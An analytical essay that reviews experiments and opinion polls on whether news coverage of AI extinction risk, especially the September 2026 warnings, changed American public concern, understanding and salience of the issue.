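Content analyses put a rough limit on how much news coverage of existential risks could have displaced coverage of AI's present harms. Existential risks appeared in about 7% of the articles on AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues collected up to October 2024. If each of those articles had replaced one on a present harm, present harms would have lost about 7% of their potential coverage. They could lose more prominence than volume, since an extinction warning is more likely to lead the news. The loss could also have been larger in September 2026, which no content analysis covers.

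*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI risk may also make people more receptive to others. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious used dials to record conservative and liberal focus groups' reactions to messages about AI. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the message that worked with men and women in both political camps began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then covered the Hugging Face attack, and ended with possible catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and Engagious didn't assign messages at random, but people who saw these risks as competing concerns would probably have reacted badly to that sequence.

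The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms is therefore weak when applied to readers' beliefs, and it has not been tested on institutions. Researchers could test it on news outlets by checking whether those that devoted the most space to an extinction warning cut their reporting on present harms in the following weeks, compared with outlets that devoted little. For a parliament, they could count hearings and bills.

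### Tone, detail and wording

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested whether an article's tone affects readers. Each of the 1,200 American participants read a fearful article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one that emphasized efforts to prevent it, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing.

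Readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance. The fearful article did more to increase support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development. A campaigner would therefore choose a tone to suit the goal. Johanna urges caution because the study tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could explain some of the results.

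Optimistic coverage can also change opinions. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating AI and increased support for subsidies. News coverage could mislead the public about AI as easily by reassuring people as by frightening them.

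Describing AI as if it were a person seems to affect readers much less than critics fear. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems in two versions. One version said that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to almost all of the 13 outcomes, including opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI. With 718 readers, the study could have missed a small effect, and reading such language for years might have more effect than reading it in one sitting.

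Another 97 people in the same study read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards they were clearly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Surprisingly, they did not clearly become more worried about losing control of AI, but the questions on control differed before and after the reading, so the study may have missed a real change. Hou and colleagues conclude that an article's substance matters more than its style.

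Adding detail seems to do little to change how concerned people are about a risk they have already heard of. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for Clearer Thinking, a website with tools and courses on reasoning and decision-making, describes an experiment with 403 Americans in October 2025. Participants said how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, including deepfakes, job losses and superintelligence. Half saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The entry on superintelligence warned that a system going out of control "could mean the end of all life on earth".

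People who read the long descriptions scored an average of 0.14 points higher on a concern scale from 0 to 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that more information doesn't meaningfully raise concern, but the study was too small to establish that. If people's average scores typically varied by about 0.9 points from person to person, the data would fit anything from a slight fall in concern to a rise of 0.3 points. That range includes the 0.28 points that Hoes and Gilardi found on a scale of the same width.

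Both groups also read about all 16 problems, so comparing them can't show whether reading about the problems at all made people more concerned. Participants answered questions about their general concern at the beginning and end of the study. Comparing those answers would have given a hint, but the report doesn't include that comparison. Even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret without a group that read nothing about AI's risks, because people may change their answers just from being asked twice.

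### Experts, outlets and probabilities

Two studies by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, used real news items instead of specially written texts. In the first, Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, 500 American and Dutch participants each read or watched one item. Their average estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

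In an April 2023 follow-up, the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven items to 50 Americans each and asked directly about their concern on a scale from 0 to 10. Concern rose by 1.5 points after an article in The Economist or a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but by 0.9 and 0.7 points after two items from Fox News. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox.

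The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets and well-known experts are more persuasive. That is plausible, but the items differed in almost every respect. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while CNN's interview was about why AI experiments must pause. To isolate the effect of an expert, an experiment would need to show two groups the same warning, attributed to a named professor for one group and to no named source for the other.

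Neither study had a control group. Participants estimated the risk of extinction, read a warning and then estimated the risk again, so many will have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The increases therefore probably overstate the effect of the warnings. These studies complement Hoes and Gilardi's, which had a control group but didn't measure how worried people were.

The two articles from Time allow a rare comparison of a stronger claim with a milder one. The stronger was Eliezer Yudkowsky's "The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down", and the milder was "Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever". Average estimates of extinction risk rose by 11 percentage points after Yudkowsky's article and by about 4 after the other, but concern rose by 1.3 points after both. With 50 people in each group, the difference in risk estimates could be partly due to chance.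 If it is real, a stronger claim can raise people's estimates of the danger more than a milder one does without making them more worried.

No published experiment appears to have varied the probability in an AI risk headline, so nobody knows whether "2% chance" frightens readers less than "10% chance", or whether leaving the number out frightens them more than either. In September 2026, editors changed the number in Hubinger's estimate or left it out.

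*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested which messages people found most compelling, and existential risk came last. Participants repeatedly saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. They never said how worried they were, so the result need not contradict the studies where such messages raised concern. A message can change many people's minds and still finish last if the others are more compelling. Most of the researchers worked for organizations that try to influence public opinion or policy on AI. Describing a concrete risk to jobs or children worked better than appealing to a consensus, which suggests that a list of worried experts may persuade fewer people than an example does.

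### What readers remember

An article that raises readers' concern can either improve or damage their understanding. Experiments on AI risk have measured concern far more often than understanding, which here means whether readers can correctly say what was claimed, who claimed it, how probable they thought it was and on what evidence.

The best evidence on how coverage affects readers' understanding comes from news about subjects other than AI. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker and colleagues (2014) gave people accurate articles under headlines that reflected either the main point or a minor one. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the past year but had fallen over the decade. A headline about the rise made the long-term fall harder to remember, although readers still predicted correctly that burglaries would continue to decline.

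The headline misled readers more when it ran above an opinion article about genetically modified food. When it mentioned health risks, readers expected more harm to public health than the article's evidence supported. Ecker and colleagues argue that a headline shapes how people interpret the article, and that people then struggle to correct their first impression.

A story about p(doom) resembles the food article more than the burglary article, because it reports conflicting judgments that no simple trend can settle. Someone who read "AI could kill all humans" above an accurate account of Hubinger's views might therefore remember the headline but forget both the "more than 10%" estimate and the low risk from current models. In Sinclair Lab's experiment, crisis headlines about the environment made people worse at remembering peripheral details, and a reader may well treat a probability or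 a speaker's name as peripheral.

Nobody appears to have tested this on AI stories. Hou and colleagues did give readers a short quiz straight after each article, and 97 of the 100 people who read the alarming excerpts got at least seven of nine questions right. So people can follow frightening articles, at least when they are paid $16.50 to read them. But the researchers used the quiz only to exclude inattentive participants and didn't repeat it later.

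In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a set of informal polls, the research group AI Impacts asked people whether they understood an argument for AI risk. Their answers measure confidence more than understanding, since people who have misunderstood an argument often think they understood it.

Readers' estimates of the danger are also a poor test of their understanding. Before seeing a news item, Georgiadis's participants put the risk of extinction at 13.5% on average, close to the 14.4% average among AI researchers in the 2023 survey, who were answering a broader question. Afterwards the participants' average was 20.3%, further from the researchers' figure. They may still have learned something, because a person can know exactly what the experts think and disagree. To test understanding, researchers would have to ask readers what the experts had said as well as what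 they themselves believed.

Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively by putting Hubinger's full statement under two headlines, one with the probability and one without. A week later, they could ask readers who had made the claim, what number he had given and whether he was talking about current models. They should also ask how worried readers were, since the headline with the number might leave people just as worried but better informed.

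### From the survey to ordinary life

Participants in these experiments had to read the texts, while ordinary readers can scroll past them. People who choose to read an article about extinction may also react differently from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development causes extinction or severe disempowerment was already 50% when they arrived and rose to 70% by the time they left.

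Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. If news coverage works the same way, it should affect people most when they first hear about extinction risk, and less as the idea becomes familiar. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 may therefore overstate how much another extinction headline affects readers in late 2026.

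The Harvard event also included a conversation that presented both sides, whereas most of the experiments presented only one. In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, people who read about existential threats saw five such headlines in a row and none about AI's benefits. Someone browsing the news usually sees a warning next to a dismissal of it. The median estimate at Harvard rose despite the opposing arguments, but people who attend an event about a book with that title aren't typical of the public.

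It is even less certain how long the effects last. Participants gave nearly all their answers within minutes or hours of reading. Georgiadis cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, but didn't test this. If the effects fade, the experiments overstate the influence of the news, but they could also understate it because real readers may see hundreds of headlines about AI in a year. Even people in the control groups had seen plenty of them, so the experiments measure the effect of a few more headlines, not the total effect of the coverage.

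The effect could be real and still hard to notice, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one adult in five reads a set of headlines like Hoes and Gilardi's, and each reader's rating rises by the full 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The national average would rise by about 0.06 points. If half of that faded within weeks, the remaining 0.03 points would be too small for an ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people to distinguish from chance.

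## What opinion polls show about coverage and public concern

Only polls can show whether a whole country has become more worried about AI, since experiments test how a few headlines affect the people who read them. If coverage drives fear of AI, concern should rise when alarming coverage surges. Checking this requires poll questions asked in the same words before and after the surge, and few exist. According to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, most surveys of opinion on AI cover only a single point in time.

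### Why polls with different wording can't be compared

Depending on the poll, between 27% and 73% of Americans saw AI as a danger to human survival in 2026. The low figure is the share who thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, in a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The high figure is the share who were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September.

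These two figures are weak evidence that the September warnings nearly tripled public fear. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, 53% called it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and pessimism almost certainly didn't halve by the following June. Polls disagreed in 2023 too. In April, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". A month later, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilization. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, in what appears to be a Politico poll of September 2026.

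| Source | Date | What people said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | Concerned that it will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | At least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| Reuters | May 2023 | Could threaten civilization | 61% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
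| Anadolu Agency | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Concerned that it could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The highest figures come from the weakest statements. People commit to very little by agreeing that AI "could potentially threaten" something, and many are concerned about disasters they consider unlikely. The answer options also affect the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys on general attitudes to AI and finds that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive.

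YouGov retested its own question in 2023 after critics complained that the poll had primed people to worry. In the first version, 20,810 adults first answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and read about a letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The second version, with 1,000 adult citizens, removed these cues, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not end humanity. In both versions, 46% were concerned, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on the surrounding questions.

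Naming AI seems to slightly raise the share of people who say they are concerned about human extinction. In the second version, 43% were concerned about extinction from any cause, fewer than were concerned about extinction from AI alone. The results are logically inconsistent, because anyone concerned about extinction from AI should also be concerned about extinction in general.

Polls that use the same wording may not be comparable either. In the first poll, 69% supported a six-month pause in some AI development. YouGov asked a third of the people in the second poll the identical question, and 61% of them supported the pause. That drop is a little too large to be chance. The news about the letter may have faded, or the change in question order may have affected the answers.

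### Headlines about the polls

News outlets sometimes exaggerate poll results. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appears to cover the Politico poll and describes respondents as afraid, but people who see a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity aren't necessarily afraid. Landymore (2026) covered the Politico poll for Futurism, a technology site, under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The 2023 Reuters headline dropped the word "could".

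Another poll, by Reuters and Ipsos, found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent "serious harm to society", but the headline on Lange's (2026) article was *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*. Readers of such headlines may overestimate how frightened other people are, which could contribute to the kind of cascade Kuran and Sunstein describe.

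### Questions repeated in the same words

YouGov has the longest polling series on the risk of extinction from AI. The table shows it alongside a broader Pew Research Center question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

| Year | YouGov: concerned about AI ending the human race | YouGov: liberals | YouGov: conservatives | Pew: more concerned than excited | Pew: adults under 30 |
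|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | – | 37% | 31% |
| 2022 | – | – | – | 38% | 29% |
| 2023 | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 42% | 45% | 52% | 42% |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 51% | 39% |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 50% | 47% |
| 2026 | 45% (April) | 61% (September) | 44% (September) | 52% (June) | 55% |

The figures in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) contain one large jump, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. This is the best match between coverage and opinion in any of the polls, because AI coverage also multiplied after ChatGPT's launch, as Ryazanov and colleagues found. But ChatGPT also let millions of people try AI and form an opinion without reading the news. Nobody can separate the two effects using one survey a year.

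YouGov's series starts too late to capture that jump, but it spans an earlier burst of extinction coverage. The extinction statement and TIME's "THE END OF HUMANITY" cover both appeared between YouGov's polls of April and November 2023. In the November poll (YouGov, 2023), 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, slightly fewer than in April. The April figure may already have been high, since the letter calling for a pause had just made news, and any increase over the summer could have faded by November. Still, the polls give little support to the idea that extinction headlines make the public permanently more afraid.

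Concern was also almost unchanged when YouGov (2026) asked again between 31 March and 2 April 2026. The political division appeared later. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported in September that the share who were concerned had risen by 19 points among liberals since 2023 and fallen by one point among conservatives. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their increase alone would have raised the national figure by about 5 points.

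Much of the rise among liberals probably came after early April, since the national figure had not changed by then. Some of it could have come earlier, because the April poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points. The rise can't be attributed specifically to the September warnings, because the attack on Hugging Face and a long argument over data centers happened in the same months.

General attitudes toward AI had become more negative well before September. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Gallup (2026) found that the share who believed AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% between its last two surveys, but the figure had been 40% in 2023. The last two surveys alone would suggest a surge of alarm, although the share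 had returned to about its 2023 level.

A pollster needs at least two surveys from before a wave of news coverage to see whether opinion was already moving. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers two surveys with the same core questions, one of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and one of 1,320 in June and July. The change between them shows how much opinion moved in a few months before the September coverage, and a third survey could show whether it then moved faster. With samples of this size, a change would have to exceed about 4 points to stand out from chance.

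### September 2026

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival, but 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. If the two polls were about the same size, the true share expecting more harm than good is unlikely to have risen by more than 3 points.

People may keep the two subjects apart. A warning about superintelligence gives them little reason to expect worse results from the chatbot they used this morning, so the coverage could have raised concern about survival without affecting expectations about daily life. Or concern about survival may have barely risen. Quinnipiac didn't report an earlier figure for that question, and 80% of Americans were already concerned about AI in general in March. The contrast is evidence that three weeks of extinction coverage didn't turn people against all aspects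 of AI, but it can't show whether they became more afraid of extinction.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, more were concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%).

Reuters and Ipsos have asked regularly since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that the share who said yes rose from 36% in August to 39% in a four-day poll that ended on 20 September. This was a record, but the series was only about six months old. The September poll included 1,277 people, and if the August poll was similar in size, a 3-point difference could easily be chance. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026)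 had put the figure at 35% before the warnings, so there may have been a small rise.

Views on the speed of AI development didn't change much either. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC between 24 and 28 September found that 64% thought so, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The comparison is rough because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion.

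The national average may hide opposite movements in the two parties. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. The questions were worded slightly differently, but that would not obviously affect one party more than the other.

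On other questions the parties were already far apart. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September. The gap of 24 points between Democrats and Republicans was similar to one found before President Trump called the warnings a hoax that month. In March, Quinnipiac had found a gap of 21 points, with 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans very concerned about AI.

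### Whether the rise lasted

If the September coverage did raise concern, the increase might have faded within weeks. No published poll appears to have repeated YouGov's extinction question in October or November, so nobody knows whether liberals stayed as worried as they were in September.

Attitudes to AI in general remained negative. On 21 October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll in which majorities held both views. The October majority may not reflect a large increase from the 39% in September, because Ipsos had found that most people call AI's impact mixed, and a question without that option will produce more negative answers.

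A later poll by Reuters and Ipsos leaves the same doubt. Newpost's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek article dated 9 December, reported that over half of Americans considered AI harmful to humanity and 13% thought its impact on society was positive. If this poll repeated the September question, the negative share had risen by more than 10 points in under three months, far more than it changed during the news wave. Yet the positive share had also risen, from 11% to 13%. The wording may have changed, since "harmful to humanity" is not the same as "a negative impact on society".

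### Concern and salience

People can worry about an issue but rarely think about it. Salience, or how high people rank an issue among their concerns, is a better guide than worry to whether the issue will affect how they vote. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

The poll's figures also suggest that belief in the danger has little to do with how people rank the issue. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI among their top two issues. About 2% thought it likely and did list AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Another 4% or so listed AI without thinking extinction likely, or roughly one in eighteen of the remaining voters. Rounding and chance could explain a difference that small. Most of the voters who listed AI didn't think extinction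 likely, so they must have had other reasons, perhaps jobs or data centers.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Opinion could then change quickly, as it did after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. The poll also predates the July incidents and the September warnings, so its 6% figure may be out of date, but no later poll seems to have asked the same question.

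Part of the gap between concern and salience comes from how easily people say they are concerned. In YouGov's second poll of 2023, AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of extinction. Two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons, two-thirds about world war, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. But 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and few of them can have thought much about it. A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* considered YouGov's question ambiguous. Some people may answer according to how likely they think extinction is, and others according to how terrible it would be.

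About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also thought it highly important to limit environmental harm and to grow the economy. Respondents didn't have to choose between these goals, as they do when they vote, so their answers don't show which goals they would give up for others.

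Support for regulation doesn't measure fear either. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that, in the first round of research, people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

### Whether people understand the claims

None of these polls asked people what experts had claimed. Reuters and Ipsos found that 69% had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, but someone could follow that news without knowing that Hubinger's 10% was a personal estimate.

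In March 2026, 45% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, about the same as the 47% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. This doesn't show that knowledge causes concern, because people who worry about AI may read more about it, and people judge their own knowledge badly. In the same poll, 56% were confident that they could recognize an AI-generated video, though 28% said they had unknowingly shared one.

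YouGov's spring 2026 poll came closer to testing people's understanding of AI. Respondents compared AI with professionals at various tasks, both as it was then and as they expected it to be in ten years. The table shows the share who thought AI was, or would be, better than the professionals.

| Task | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
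| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

On average, Americans expected almost no progress in AI over ten years, yet 45% in the same poll were concerned about AI ending the human race. September's warnings were about systems far more capable than today's, so some people may fear extinction without accepting, or even knowing, the argument behind the fear. These are aggregate results, though, so the people who worry about extinction could be the ones who expect rapid progress. When YouGov asked whether AI would *eventually* become more intelligent than people, 54% said it already had or was at least somewhat likely to.

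People's views on AI are also more mixed than a single question about risk suggests. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a survey from October 2025, 69.5% of respondents thought using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% thought it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% thought both.

A pollster could test whether coverage informs or misleads people by asking them before and after a wave of news what probability of extinction they think a typical AI researcher gives.

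### What else changed

Even a clear rise in concern during a wave of news coverage would not prove that the coverage caused it. For example, most people can only have learned about the July attack on Hugging Face from the news, but the attack itself gave them a reason to worry.

Fear of losing work grew too. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported in June that 53% feared AI could put someone in their household out of work. This followed a wave of AI-related job cuts, including the software company Intuit's announcement that it would lay off 17% of its staff. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Over the same period, overall concern about AI rose by 16 points among young adults but stayed at 59% among people over 65. A general increase in frightening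 coverage wouldn't easily explain this difference, unless young adults had seen more of it.

In a March Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed having a data center built in their community, and 72% of those opponents mentioned electricity costs. A local grievance like this could lead someone to answer more negatively about AI in a general poll without making them more afraid of extinction.

Personal use of AI also grew. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If using AI caused this difference, the spread of AI during 2025 would have raised national concern by about 3 points (13% of adults × 26 points), even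 if press coverage had no effect. But AI use probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because young people were also much more worried than older people.

Political loyalty may determine whether a warning has any effect. When Engagious told people that they should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe, liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The growing concern among liberals fits that result better than it fits the idea that exposure to coverage alone raises concern. In the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected up to October 2024, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, yet conservatives were no more worried in 2026 than in 2023. American politics can't be the whole explanation, since YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported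 growing worry in Britain in the week of the warnings.

Connecting a rise in concern to competition between outlets would be even harder. Coverage could have become more alarming because a post on X went viral, because AI systems had become more dangerous, or because rival editors had strengthened their headlines, and a national poll would look the same in all three cases. Researchers would need to interview the same people before and after a news wave and record which outlets they read. They could then check whether concern rose more among readers of outlets that had strengthened a headline in response to a rival than among similar readers of other outlets.
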